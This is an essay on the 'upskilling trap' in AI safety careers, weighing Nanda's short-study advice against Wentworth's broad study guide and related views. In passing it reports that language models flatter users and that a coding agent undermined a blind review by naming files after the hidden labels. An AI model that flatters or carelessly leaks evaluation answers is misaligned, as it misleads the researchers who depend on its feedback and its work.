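# The upskilling trap in AI safety: when to stop studying and start research

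## What the upskilling trap is and how people fall into it

AI safety research tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of it is alignment research, which aims to build systems that do what people intend. Many people come to the field from other work and first need to learn new skills, mostly in machine learning and in research itself, which is known as upskilling. People fall into the upskilling trap when they keep preparing because they don't yet feel ready and have no rule for when to stop. Researchers disagree about how much preparation is right. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, sets newcomers a limit of about one month, while John Wentworth, who works on alignment theory, has published a study guide that can take years to finish.

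*We do not live by course alone* (Rogero, 2026) describes a pattern among people who call Joe Rogero for advice. A typical caller has read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book on the danger of superhuman AI, and has taken two introductory courses, one from the training organisation BlueDot Impact and one from the Center for AI Safety. The caller asks which course to take next, or whether to apply to ARENA or MATS, two well-known programmes. Rogero has helped to teach several such courses and thinks some of them are good, but often advises callers to take none and instead pick a topic, set a deadline a few weeks away and produce something, even if it turns out badly. Rogero's example is a short memo on how investigators could use publicly available information to enforce the European Union's AI Act, which took about a month of part-time work. The memo was the final project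 of an AI safety course, so a course can also help people start producing work.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week bootcamp in London that teaches the engineering skills behind AI safety research. About thirty participants work through coding exercises in pairs and finish with a one-week project. The organisers also publish the exercises online for free.

MATS is a full-time fellowship in which newcomers do research under an experienced mentor, often from a company such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, on a stipend of $5,000 a month. It lasts ten to twelve weeks, and fellows who do well can apply for a further six to twelve months. Applicants need no earlier experience in AI safety, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. A caller who lists ARENA and MATS together as possible next courses is therefore comparing a course with a research post.

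### Why preparation extends itself

Students can't learn from the study material itself when to stop. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made this point in its *Alignment Research Field Guide* (2019), a handbook for local volunteer research groups. The guide says that there will always be more to learn, and that it is hard to predict how much a person needs to know before doing original thinking. *7 traps that (we think) new alignment researchers often fall into* (Akash and Thomas Larsen, 2022) describes how, as a result, people study machine learning without knowing how long to spend on it or what evidence should lead them to stop.

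A timetable limits how long people study only if someone enforces it. Participants in ARENA's London course leave many exercises undone, because the week on transformers and interpretability has held as many as nine days of them, but the course still ends after its final week. People studying at home have no fixed end date. ARENA invites them to work through the online materials at their own pace, and *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, by a graduate of the London course, advises them to skip whatever interests them less. A commenter on that post calculated that someone who completes one day's content each week would need twenty weeks for twenty days of exercises, which the commenter rounded up to half a year, and would not start a first project until then.

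Study also produces gains that the student can see. Each ARENA exercise isolates one small concept and comes with a solution. ARENA asked the 26 participants in its eighth run, in May and June 2026, to rate their skills out of ten before and after the program. Their average rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0 for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and from 3.7 to 7.3 for evaluating language models. One participant spent a day building the language model GPT-2 from scratch and felt they had learned months' worth of work in a few hours.

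Research is seldom rewarding in that way. Experiments can fail for weeks, and there is no solution sheet to show whether the idea or the code is at fault. It seems plausible that people who can choose will drift back to the exercises, but this is an inference. ARENA's ratings show only that participants notice their own improvement.

People who wait to start research until they have no gaps in their knowledge put it off further with every paper they read, because reading reveals new gaps. To follow a paper on sparse autoencoders, a tool for separating a network's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret, they need some linear algebra, a working knowledge of transformers (the architecture behind language models) and several earlier papers, each with prerequisites of its own. The ARENA graduate had heard that the one day on sparse autoencoders could fill a week. The idea that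 reading delays people in this way is again inference, but it fits what newcomers report. An organiser who interviewed people with technical backgrounds reported in *Please help me find research on aspiring AI Safety folk* that they often felt overwhelmed by the amount to learn and saw no clear way to navigate it.

Several of these writers also think people are waiting for permission. MIRI's team wrote that impostor syndrome can lead to "endless hesitation" or to relying too heavily on existing authorities. In *Let’s talk about Impostor syndrome in AI safety*, a psychotherapist who works with people in the field blames impostor syndrome on the importance of the problem, the ability of the people the field attracts, and a surge of newcomers larger than the field can absorb. Rogero makes fun of the idea that twenty weeks of online courses turn someone into an "Officially Licensed Person Whose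 Opinions Matter".

None of them quite spells out the next step in the argument, which may be the most important. A certificate is good evidence that someone finished a course, but weak evidence that they can find a research question and answer it. Only attempting research tests that. People who wait until they feel capable before trying never get the evidence that might change how they feel, and meanwhile taking another course seems like a sensible way to deal with their doubt.

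Wanting permission is sometimes reasonable. A commenter with 22 years in the technology industry told Rogero that a handful of organisations control the field's money and opportunities and dismiss work by people without the right credentials. The commenter added that many people lack the free time to make things. Rogero agreed about time and said the post was for people with some slack in their lives. Rogero did not concede the point about credentials, and mentioned having taken direction from a high-school dropout. That single anecdote is not enough to establish how funders treat outsiders. Even if the commenter is right, people can show a finished project to gatekeepers, as Rogero recommends doing in an application to MATS.

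### The argument since 2019

MIRI's team objected to thinking of research as "study, then contribute", because it leads people to absorb information for its own sake. Someone who decides to just read papers tacitly assumes that other people know exactly what he or she needs to know. The team proposed starting from one's own confusions instead. They suggested writing down what you don't understand, choosing the question that interests you most, and restating it until it becomes a claim that is definitely true or definitely false, returning to papers and proofs when the question calls for them. The first five ideas will probably be wrong, but the team advised trying to make them work anyway to find out what goes wrong. MIRI works on mathematical theory, the kind of research for which Wentworth recommends the most study, so this warning does not come from experimenters who have no use for theory.

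The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied in December 2019 and agreed with half of this. Shah often met people who planned to learn linear algebra, probability theory, computational complexity, machine learning and deep reinforcement learning before starting on AI safety. Shah thought this plan was wrong, and suspected it was encouraged by published syllabuses and a general sense that one must be an expert before doing research. But Shah disagreed with the guide's relaxed attitude to existing work. Shah thought a newcomer should have questions almost immediately, and that one of the first things to do with a question is to find and read what others have written on it.

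They disagree about how valuable it is to work something out from first principles. Shah accepted that doing so helps people understand why things are as they are, because they also try the approaches that fail, and that nobody can do it properly after reading the answer. Shah also accepted that readers may adopt a flawed technique when they would have caught the flaw by deriving it themselves, and recommended learning to question the assumptions in an argument. But Shah thought these benefits were almost never worth the time, and that only someone who wanted to understand a subject as deeply as possible, however long it took, should refuse to read about it.

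Shah's version is a form of just-in-time learning, which means learning a subject when a project turns out to need it. Its practical advantage over both the syllabus and the guide is that readers can stop once they have answered their question, whereas people working through a list of prerequisites have no such stopping point.

In their September 2022 list, Akash and Larsen made the complaint more specific. They wrote that some newcomers believe they must be up to date on the literature before offering their own ideas. They replied that certain kinds of idea come more easily before reading the literature, because other people's ways of framing a problem are hard to ignore afterward. They also described people who pursue a proxy goal, such as getting better at machine learning, and lose sight of its purpose. This can happen in a project as well as in a course. They had seen people begin projects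 of three months or more without a clear account of how the work would reduce any risk.

Finally, they thought newcomers spend too long on fundamental mathematics and computer science, citing MIRI's own list of recommended courses and Wentworth's study guide as examples. Completing these, or taking a degree, normally takes several years, but they claimed that people can get near the frontier of alignment knowledge in six months to a year. They gave no evidence for that figure, and a commenter asked how to do it. The next year Akash, writing as Orpheus16 (2023), included both the list and the MIRI guide in *Leveling Up*, a collection for researchers with up to two years' experience.

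Nearly all of this advice sounds just as sensible in reverse. One could equally tell people to read the literature before offering ideas so that they don't repeat other people's mistakes, not to neglect the mathematics, and to build general skills first because nobody knows yet which ones the problem will require. Experienced people do give such advice. *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* recommends entering a good graduate school, concentrating first on learning what helps one personally to understand AI safety, and not worrying about contributing too early. Critch also calls this step learning by doing, so the disagreement is more about when to aim at a contribution than about whether to do anything practical. Akash and Larsen acknowledged the difficulty by closing with a reminder of the "law of equal and opposite advice" and saying that a person can go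 too far the other way, for example by never learning the relevant mathematics at all.

So the warning is useful only to people who know which mistake is more common, or at least which one they are making. One commenter on the 2022 list doubted that its authors could know. The commenter pointed out that many researchers with important contributions hold doctorates, and that since nobody was close to solving alignment, nobody could say that a quick route to the current frontier was enough. Another replied that if transformative AI might be two or three years away, two years of background study would use up most of the time left. That reply depends on a forecast, and it does not show that people who skip the study do useful work.

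There is little evidence of how common the trap is. Rogero, MIRI's team, and Akash and Larsen all generalise from people they have met, and none gives a count. Rogero's callers are also a skewed sample, because someone who books a call to ask about courses is more likely than most to be stuck on them. People who started a project too early and floundered, or who started one and did well, had less reason to ask about courses. These accounts do show that the trap exists and that people who advise newcomers often see it.

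### Waiting for an acceptance

Some people who never start research spend their time on applications rather than studying. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* describes a full-time move into AI safety that began in March 2025, with most of the first seven months spent applying for jobs and fellowships. The odds of success are poor. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run, up from about 370 for the previous one, and 26 people completed the course. *Problems of people new to AI safety and my project ideas* concludes from interviews with newcomers that the field as a whole has far more junior people than it can absorb.

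An applicant of this kind may feel ready and be waiting for someone else's decision, while a person in the upskilling trap is waiting to feel more confident. They also practise different things. The post's author came to think that repeated applications train a person to signal competence at the expense of becoming competent. The author suggests choosing a risk, finding out who is already working to reduce it, and writing to them with a specific offer of help. The two problems can reinforce each other, though, when a rejected applicant signs up for another course to improve the next application.

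The author limits the advice to people who expect powerful AI soon, have struggled to find a position, can motivate themselves and have a sufficient financial safety net. Commenters stressed the last condition. People with children or student loans cannot work unpaid, and one commenter thought that anyone leaving a job should have enough savings to last at least six months longer than they plan to be out of work. Another warned that policy work is hard to start without contacts and credentials, and that beginners who don't know the field can do harm. A commenter suggested that people who need their salary keep their job and start with four to eight hours a week.

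## The case for starting research after a month of study

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies what neural networks compute by examining their activations and weights. In September 2025 he published an updated guide for people who want to do this kind of research, including those with no supervisor. He advises them to learn the bare minimum quickly and pick up the rest by doing research. He divides the process into three stages and sets a length for each, so readers know when to stop studying even if they don't feel finished.

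Stage 1 covers the basics and lasts at most a month, by which Nanda means about 200 hours of full-time work. He accepts that people with less time will take longer. At ten hours a week, 200 hours takes twenty weeks, as long as ARENA's exercises take at one day a week. So a part-time student can follow Nanda's advice and still spend nearly five months preparing. Nanda also assumes that readers already know basic Python and introductory machine learning concepts, and anyone who doesn't will need extra time to learn them.

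Stage 2 is two to four weeks of mini-projects, throwaway pieces of research that take one to five days each. Nanda tells people not to worry about choosing the best project or writing it up. He suggests repeating a published result and then extending it, for example by trying the method on a newer model. People who learn nothing in two hours should try another approach, he says, and can switch problems after two or three dead ends. When a project ends, they should spend at least an hour reviewing what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently.

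In stage 3, people work in research sprints of one or two weeks and review each one to decide whether to continue. They change direction unless the project seems truly promising. Nanda expects many projects to fail, and this rule keeps a beginner from spending months on the first ambitious idea. Sprints that go well lead to longer projects and public write-ups, which he considers a newcomer's best credential.

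### What to know before the first project

Before stage 2, Nanda wants people to be fluent with vectors and matrices and to have written a small transformer from scratch. They also need to be able to run experiments with at least one software library for interpretability, and they should have read one paper closely from start to finish. He counts four techniques as essential:

- **Activation patching:** copying some of a model's activations from one run into another to see whether the output changes.
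- **Linear probes:** training a simple classifier on the activations to find out whether they carry a particular piece of information.
- **Sparse autoencoders:** using one that somebody else has trained. Beginners don't need to train their own.
- **Maximum activating examples:** searching a body of text for the passages to which one part of the network responds most strongly.

His test is whether someone can code each technique on a simple model such as GPT-2 Small and explain it correctly to a friend or a language model. They can look things up and get help with the code. To check the explanation, he suggests giving it to a language model along with a review paper and asking what the explanation missed. Because models tend to flatter their users, he advises pretending that someone else wrote the explanation.

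Nanda's earlier guides used tests like these and set no overall deadline. In a list of prerequisites, Nanda and Smith wrote that people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need, and that anyone who can code and train a tiny GPT-2 basically understands the transformer. A later guide recommended spending at least a third of the time writing code and checking that you understand 80% of a tutorial's solutions. Such tests don't help much with the upskilling trap, because people who lack confidence can always decide that they haven't quite passed, so the deadline is more useful for them.

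### Why Nanda puts projects first

Nanda thinks people who study without a project can't easily tell which knowledge matters. Once they start a project, they run into particular gaps and go back to fill them. This just-in-time learning is much like Shah's advice to read in order to answer a question. Nanda is happy for someone to stop an experiment for half a day to learn some background.

He also argues that people should start with the skills that give the fastest feedback. Someone writing experiment code gets an error or a result within minutes. It takes days to find out whether you are exploring a problem well, and weeks to find out whether it was right to continue with a project. Learning to come up with good ideas takes months, because a researcher usually has to pursue an idea for some time before finding out whether it was good. A beginner who spends a month on sprints gets feedback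 on two to four choices of project, but might run hundreds of small experiments in the same month.

Nanda therefore tells beginners to practise running and interpreting experiments first, and to mostly ignore research taste, the judgement of which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. Until they develop their own taste, they can rely on other people's by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor. Later they can practise it more directly by predicting, before a meeting, what a mentor will say, or by guessing a paper's methods and results from its introduction.

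Nanda gives similar advice to people who are still choosing a field. When a commenter asked whether to spend hours, days or weeks comparing research areas before learning the basics of one, he replied that trying a small project over a weekend would probably teach them more about whether the work suited them than a lot of reading and thinking.

### An example: making a model more cheerful

In one of Nanda's exercises, the learner tries to make GPT-2 Small write happier text by changing its activations while it runs. Nanda includes it in stage 1 as coding practice, but it is small enough to treat as a first mini-project, and it shows what a beginner might learn this way.

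The beginner first asks another language model to write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones. They run each prompt through GPT-2 Small and record the activations at the middle layer, in what researchers call the residual stream. This is a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) that every layer reads and adds to. In GPT-2 Small the list has 768 numbers. Averaging over the tokens in a prompt gives one vector per prompt. If h₁ to h₃₂ are the vectors for the happy prompts and s₁ to s₃₂ those for the sad ones, the steering vector v is the difference between the two averages:

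v = (h₁ + … + h₃₂)/32 − (s₁ + … + s₃₂)/32

The beginner then adds a multiple of v to the residual stream at the same layer while the model generates text. If x is the original activation and α is the chosen multiple, the new activation is:

x′ = x + αv

Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for happy prompts and (1, 1) for sad ones. Then v would be (2, 0), and setting α to 3 would add 6 to the first number and leave the second unchanged. The beginner generates text from a few test prompts with several values of α, including zero, and has a language model rate how happy each output seems. If the steering works, the ratings go up.

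The code is short, but a beginner can go wrong in several ways. The activations on a prompt's first token are often abnormally large, so Nanda advises leaving that token out of the averages. To understand why, a beginner has to learn something about attention, the mechanism that moves information between tokens. Nanda also warns that the results depend heavily on α. A small α may change nothing and a very large one can turn the output into nonsense, so it is worth comparing the length of αv with the length of x.

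More seriously, v contains every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including differences unrelated to mood. If the happy prompts mention birthdays more often, the steered model may write about birthdays, and the rating model may score that as happiness. The beginner can only catch this by reading the prompts and the outputs.

They also need something to compare the result with. Nanda gives the example of RMU, a method for making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well as the steering vector its developers believed was meaningful, because adding any very large vector broke the model. A beginner can check for this by repeating the experiment with a random vector of the same length as v. They should also test whether asking for cheerful text works better, since Nanda thinks steering is only useful if it beats changing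 the prompt.

By this point the beginner has a reason to learn about vector lengths, attention and experimental controls. They don't yet need computational complexity or deep reinforcement learning, two of the subjects newcomers told Shah they planned to study first. A natural next project is one of Nanda's suggested starting points, a paper that used a similar subtraction to find a single direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. The technique is still current. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) compared single neurons with trained steering methods and found that the neurons steered models about as well.

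### What the argument assumes

This approach works best when experiments are cheap and fast, which is partly why Nanda recommends mechanistic interpretability to people learning alone. Simple experiments on small models take minutes, and a free online notebook is enough for a model the size of GPT-2. If each experiment took a day, a five-day mini-project would produce about five results, and changing approach after two hours without learning anything would make no sense. People doing mathematical or conceptual work may have no experiments to run.

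Larger projects also cost more. A fellow who attended MATS in early 2026 had a computing budget of $1,000 a week and, with a teammate, asked for another $3,000. The fellow concluded that paying for serious research out of a salary would have been largely impossible. Someone working alone can do the mini-projects at home, but may need funding to turn a good sprint into a full project.

Coding agents have made experiments quicker since Nanda wrote the guide. Willison (2026) quotes the researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who says he can now find out whether a question is worth pursuing with the agent Claude Code and a few days of computing, without taking up anyone else's time. The MATS fellow also relied on Claude Code but found it careless about scientific method. When the fellow asked it to arrange a blind review of a dataset, it often gave the files names that included the behaviour the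 reviewers were supposed to guess. A beginner who can't recognise that mistake will get wrong answers faster. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that when the aim is to learn, people should write the code themselves and use a language model only as a tutor.

The argument about feedback has a weakness. An error message shows beginners that their code is broken, but a wrong result can look exactly like a right one. Nanda himself warns that giving a model text in the wrong format may make it only slightly worse, so people don't notice that the mistake is corrupting their results. He counts spotting such subtle errors among the slower skills. Beginners on their own could repeat the same mistake through dozens of quick experiments, which is one reason he urges them to find a mentor, though he doesn't tell them to wait for one before starting.

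Agents may also make it a bigger mistake to leave research taste until late. Anthropic, announcing a residency in November 2026 for senior people from other technical fields, wrote that as models improve, AI research increasingly depends on good judgement about which problems to pursue and how to plan the work. But the company was looking for professors, founders and senior engineers, who have had years to develop that judgement elsewhere, so its view doesn't imply that a beginner can learn taste first. If anything, faster experiments should help beginners learn it sooner, because they can find out earlier which of their ideas were bad.

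Another argument for a short period of study is that the field changes quickly. In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and toward problems that bear directly on making AI safe. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Someone who spent that year mastering the older literature would have prepared for work that both teams now emphasise less. Nanda's list of techniques will also become outdated, though the linear algebra will stay useful.

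### Where Nanda limits the advice

Nanda wrote the guide for mechanistic interpretability and doesn't present it as a plan for all of AI safety. He says there is no single correct way to learn research, and that he calls something a mistake when he often sees people do it and thinks it serves them badly.

Nanda also separates being ready to do research from being ready for a job. His curriculum prepares people for independent work and is often enough for an academic lab, but most industry labs expect much stronger engineering. Their researchers work in large, complex codebases shared with hundreds of colleagues, and learning to do that takes far longer than a month. Weak engineering is one of the most common reasons his team turns down candidates who otherwise seem promising. People who want such a job may have good reason to keep building those skills, though he suggests doing so by working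 in bigger codebases, ideally with more experienced programmers.

Nanda had advised beginners to avoid highly technical papers. A commenter on the guide asked why people build on methods when they lack the background to understand how those methods work or where they fail. The commenter suggested that they might be overconfident, which sometimes helps, or that the most ambitious papers might get the most attention, but wasn't satisfied with either explanation. The commenter also noted that the resulting work can copy the superficial features of earlier research without its substance.

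Starting early probably makes this more likely. Nanda's remedy is to choose small, well-defined projects, but beginners can't always tell which papers are beyond them. His requirement that they explain each technique before using it is a better safeguard, as long as they also explain the method they plan to build on and not only the four techniques on his list.

### How Nanda chooses the people he mentors

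Nanda's selection process for MATS follows the same principles. In August 2025, *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* asked applicants to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours to write a summary. About 32 people would then join a five-week online programme, with three part-time weeks of preparation that included mini-projects, then a two-week sprint in pairs. The eight or so with the best sprint projects would go on to twelve weeks of research. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) announced the same numbers of places for a later round, which closed on 23 December.

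This is a lot to ask of applicants. According to MATS (2026), most people finished its general application for summer 2026 in one to two hours. For winter 2027, MATS told applicants to set aside a few hours, plus three to five more for a coding test if they reached that stage of the empirical research track. Nanda defends his longer task as a realistic trial of research that teaches people something even if he rejects them. He also thinks it helps him find good applicants who don't look impressive on paper.

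In an earlier cohort, five of Nanda's eight scholars had little experience of mechanistic interpretability, and he reports that they did very well. He has now worked with about 60 scholars, according to MATS's *Neel Nanda* page. But applicants can study for as long as they like before starting the task, so their success doesn't show that a month is enough. He also chose these people for their research ability and met each pair for an hour and a half every week, advantages that someone working alone after a month of study doesn't have.

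### Who else recommends starting early

Gabe Mukobi gives similar advice for empirical machine learning research in AI safety more broadly. Mukobi warns against studying too much and recommends learning the fundamentals in one or two classes, then doing many manageable projects. If each class takes ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, one or two classes would take 140 to 280 hours, which is close to Nanda's 200. For people who already know some coding, calculus and linear algebra, Mukobi also lists a 12-hour introduction to neural networks and language models. Mukobi adds that theoretical research needs more mathematics.

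Mukobi's plan depends more on other people than Nanda's does, because its projects are supposed to involve talented collaborators or a mentor with time to meet. When a commenter asked how to find them, Mukobi suggested classmates, fellowships such as MATS, online forums and local AI safety groups. The plan offers no clear next step for someone who can't find anyone, whereas Nanda's mini-projects can be done alone.

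The one-month limit is Nanda's own, and MATS mentors vary in what they look for in newcomers. Arthur Conmy, a former scholar of Nanda's who now works on his team, comes fairly close to Nanda's view. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy* page, he highly values carrying out projects quickly and finds it easier to steer someone's project than to teach them to work fast from scratch. This preference concerns whom to mentor, so a beginner can't infer from it how long to study.

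Dan Murfet and Jesse Hoogland, whose mentoring involves a mathematical approach called singular learning theory, ask for more. By default they look for publications as evidence of research ability, according to MATS's *Dan Murfet, Jesse Hoogland* page. They don't expect applicants to know the theory, but ask those who pass the first round to do some background reading.

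## The case for studying longer first, and the research it suits

Wentworth works on a theory of agency, a mathematical account of how people, animals, markets or AI systems pursue goals. He tells newcomers who want to do similar research to study a lot, and expects most other alignment researchers to recommend less. In *Study Guide*, he argues that if existing methods were enough, alignment wouldn't be a problem that nobody understands. He concludes that researchers have to bring in ideas from other fields, without knowing beforehand which fields will help.

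Just-in-time learning depends on people noticing what they don't know. A beginner who can't follow the linear algebra in a paper knows which subject to study. But people can't look up a method they have never heard of, and they won't learn from a failed proof that economists solved a similar problem decades ago. Wentworth suggests reading about many methods once or twice, enough to know what each is for, and returning to the details if one looks useful.

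For example, in one of the guide's problems, several economists meet in a bar, each with a basket of goods, and the student has to work out who ends up with what after they trade. Wentworth suggests first learning convex optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best value of certain well-behaved functions, often under constraints.

Suppose there are two economists. The first has three apples and one loaf, and the second has one apple and three loaves. Each values a apples and b loaves at ln a + ln b, so every extra apple is worth a little less than the one before. A student who knows some optimisation can look for the division that makes the total value as large as possible:

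maximise ln a₁ + ln b₁ + ln a₂ + ln b₂, where a₁ + a₂ = 4 and b₁ + b₂ = 4

The answer is two apples and two loaves each. The method also gives each good a Lagrange multiplier, which measures how much the total would rise if there were slightly more of that good. Both multipliers here are 1/2, and they act as prices. Since apples and loaves cost the same, the first economist can swap an apple for a loaf, which is the trade the second one wants. (With less even baskets, the student would also have to weight the two economists' values so that both could afford their share.) Someone who had never studied constrained optimisation would be unlikely to look for prices there. Wentworth thinks a successful theory of agency will very likely involve market-like mathematics.

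Language models probably weaken Wentworth's argument. A researcher can now describe a problem to a chatbot and ask which fields have studied something similar, which wasn't practical when he wrote the guide. But the researcher still has to describe the problem in general enough terms and judge whether the suggested method fits, and wide reading should help with both.

### What is on Wentworth's list

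Beyond high-school subjects, the guide lists nine foundation topics, including data structures, differential equations and microeconomics. It also outlines an imaginary degree in agency and alignment with another fifteen entries, including causality, game theory, biology, control theory and statistical mechanics. Wentworth adds seventeen subjects, from robotics to mathematical finance, that he finds useful in general but less useful for alignment.

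If each of the first 24 entries took as long as a class of ten hours a week for fourteen weeks, all of them would take 3,360 hours, or nearly seventeen months at the 200 hours a month that Nanda allows for the basics. This estimate is very rough, because some entries are a single book and others cover several courses. For linear algebra alone, Wentworth read three textbooks and took two courses, then took two more on linear systems.

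He says the advice isn't for people who struggle with a normal course load. He also tells readers that "you absolutely do not need to study all of this", because each topic just adds to the range of ideas a researcher can draw on. But if every topic helps a little and none is essential, readers have no natural place to stop, so the guide does little to protect them from the upskilling trap.

In other ways Wentworth is closer to Nanda than you might expect from the length of the list. He prefers breadth to depth, because the first exposure to a subject usually teaches the most, and he often recommends skipping prerequisites. When a commenter defended real analysis, abstract algebra and topology as the foundations of modern mathematics, Wentworth replied that he would skip exactly these kinds of prerequisites, because later courses usually review the useful parts. The commenter pointed out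 that most universities treat them as advanced courses. Wentworth accepted that his own college was unusual and suggested that students elsewhere go straight to graduate-level mathematics.

Wentworth also wants people to use what they learn straight away. He recommends keeping 10 to 20 hard problems in mind and trying each new method on one of them. A method that never helps with any of them may not be worth more time, however general it is said to be. He studied most of the topics because they bore on a problem that interested him. Shah would probably approve, though Wentworth has many questions open at once and follows them into more distant fields.

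Commenters disagreed about whether the plan was realistic. One called the list too big for anybody to cover in a reasonable time, compared it to designing your own doctorate, and recommended finding established mentors instead. Another worried that people who only ever learn the basics get into the habit of ignoring details, and suggested studying one or two small topics in extreme depth. A third returned four years later and realised they had studied almost everything on the list. They enjoyed having the toolkit and found it useful for modelling the world, but said they did not yet know whether it would help improve the world.

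The evidence for the guide is mostly Wentworth's own career. He says his key ideas about alignment came from many different fields, but nobody knows how many people studied as widely and produced nothing. He presents the guide as a reflection of his own path, useful for fairly theoretical and very technical work like his. In *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, he describes being self-employed and setting his own research agenda. Someone who joins an existing project can learn which methods they need from colleagues and earlier papers, so they have less reason to study this widely.

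One critic thinks it is too much background even for conceptual research, which has steps that stay difficult however much mathematics someone knows. The critic suggests that people first learn to do research, perhaps through half a PhD or by working with someone experienced. They would learn the obvious prerequisites (for the critic, linear algebra, basic probability and algorithms) and pick up everything else as needed. The critic also wants them to be able to pose and solve small problems, because that gives them some feedback. MIRI's theorists lean the same way, so people who do this kind of work don't agree that it requires years of preparation.

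### Wentworth's exercises at MATS

Wentworth has also mentored in MATS, where his training was mostly practice. A participant describes it in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth*. The group met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour.

In the first week, participants proposed ways to align AI while their partners tried to break each proposal. They also had to catch a metal ball in a cup as it rolled off a toy-car track, using as few attempts as possible to work out where the cup should go. In another exercise, they imagined a computer that could finish any program within microseconds, and had to write a program for it that would, for example, find the goals hidden inside a neural network. Since computing power was no longer an obstacle, they could see which parts of the problem they didn't understand from what they couldn't write.

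Later they looked for ways published experiments might not measure what their authors thought, and wrote explanations of mathematical topics slightly beyond their grasp. They turned an intuitive idea, the boundary between an agent and the rest of the world, into a formal definition. They also looked for existing evidence about alignment proposals. Wentworth compared one proposal, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, to a jury trial. Juries often get things wrong, so he took this as a bad sign for the proposal.

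This participant and some others found the week on experiments the hardest. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and then had to compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its Hessian, a matrix that describes how the network's error curves as its weights change. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue is the amount. In a trained network, a tiny eigenvalue means that the weights can move slightly in that direction with almost no effect on the error. The participant didn't get far, and Wentworth later recorded lectures on applied linear algebra that covered some of what the group had found difficult.

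This is good evidence that some research needs more mathematics than beginners have. It is equally good evidence that attempting the work is a way to find this out, because the participant noticed the gap only when the exercise went wrong.

In the workshop on conjectures, many participants turned an intuitive concept into mathematics and stopped there, without claiming that anything followed from it. Knowing more mathematics would not have fixed this. Wentworth blamed his own teaching and thought he should have stressed that a conjecture needs some properties that you assume and others that you derive from them. He also thought many of the other exercises needed more time. In the last week the participant struggled to make a good plan, partly because they still didn't know how to divide their time between upskilling and direct work.

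### Gaps that learners can't see

Wentworth worries about methods in distant fields, and Justin Skycak's *The Importance of Learning Your Prerequisites* makes a similar argument about ordinary school and university mathematics. Someone who wants to understand backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each weight in a neural network, might ask what the curly "d" in the formula means, then why the derivatives are multiplied together, and so on back to something they already know. In Skycak's view, they end up badly reinventing the syllabus of a calculus course, because people who don't know a subject can't tell what they have left out. They keep getting stuck, and most eventually give up.

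Skycak thinks it makes sense to choose what to study by working backwards from the goal. Machine learning, for example, requires calculus, linear algebra and probability, but not number theory. Skycak then wants people to learn each subject in order from a well-designed course. The argument draws on research into mastery learning, in which students must show that they understand one topic before moving on to the next. But that research concerns how well students learn a known body of material, so it can't establish how much of that material a researcher needs.

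The best reply is that beginners can use Nanda's list, which should have fewer of the gaps Skycak describes because Nanda already knows the field. They can also take a proper course when a project shows they need one. Skycak comes close to accepting this in *The Value of Foundational Math Knowledge in Machine Learning*. In Skycak's view, people excited about machine learning are welcome to jump in, as long as they are honest about whether they are making progress. If they start to flail, doubt themselves or lose interest, they should go back to the foundations. Skycak still expects nearly everyone who skips the foundations to end up doing so.

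A learner with a background in iPhone app development did much the same after ARBOx, an AI safety bootcamp in Oxford with a week of prerequisites and two weeks of in-person teaching. The learner was often the weaker partner in pair exercises because of gaps in linear algebra and PyTorch, the software library most researchers use to build neural networks. After the bootcamp, they spent about four weeks on the fundamentals in ARENA's materials, working more slowly than the course intends and making flashcards.

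Spending a month this way seems sensible, since the learner knew which gaps to fill. The account doesn't show whether the month led to better research. While applying for a part-time research programme, the learner decided that engineering probably suited them better.

### Starting too soon

Skycak assumes that people will notice when they are flailing, but they may not. One commenter on an essay that urged people to just do a project said that too many people don't feel held back enough, such as someone who starts a deep reinforcement learning project without first working through an introductory course like *Spinning Up in Deep RL*. Another reader replied that such a person would soon realize they were out of their depth and could take the course then.

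The commenter wasn't convinced. Beginners have heard that machine learning is an art in which you adjust settings until something works, so they may think their confusion is normal. The software may also change their rewards without warning. Suppose a beginner gives an agent 1 point for picking up a key and 10 for opening the door, but the algorithm caps every reward at 1. The agent then earns as much for the key as for the door. The beginner could spend days adjusting the points without learning why nothing changes. They may not know there is a standard tool for plotting training progress. A good course covers these things in a sensible order.

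The essay suggests that people who aren't sure should try the harder thing first and fall back on the course if necessary. That doesn't help someone who can't tell that anything is wrong. It's safer to begin by repeating a published result, as Nanda suggests for mini-projects, because the beginner then knows roughly what score to expect, and a large shortfall is a warning. For deep reinforcement learning, where mistakes are easy to miss, it seems reasonable to do the introductory course first.

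### Learning before contributing

Andrew Critch advises learning first for a different reason. In an email that a colleague published with his permission as *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, he worried that people who feel pressure to contribute to safety will start pretending, to themselves or others, that whatever they are doing is relevant. He had seen people who care about climate change do this with their research on the roots of a fairly arbitrary tree species. If AI companies fill up with people like this, he thought, everyone will get a false sense of security.

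Critch tells graduate students not to claim that their early work helps anyone else. What a student needs to learn may be quite different from what the field needs. He thinks they should consume more than they produce early on, though he is happy for them to learn by producing things of little value to others. Once they have learned enough to contribute, he says, they should start thinking about what their research will achieve.

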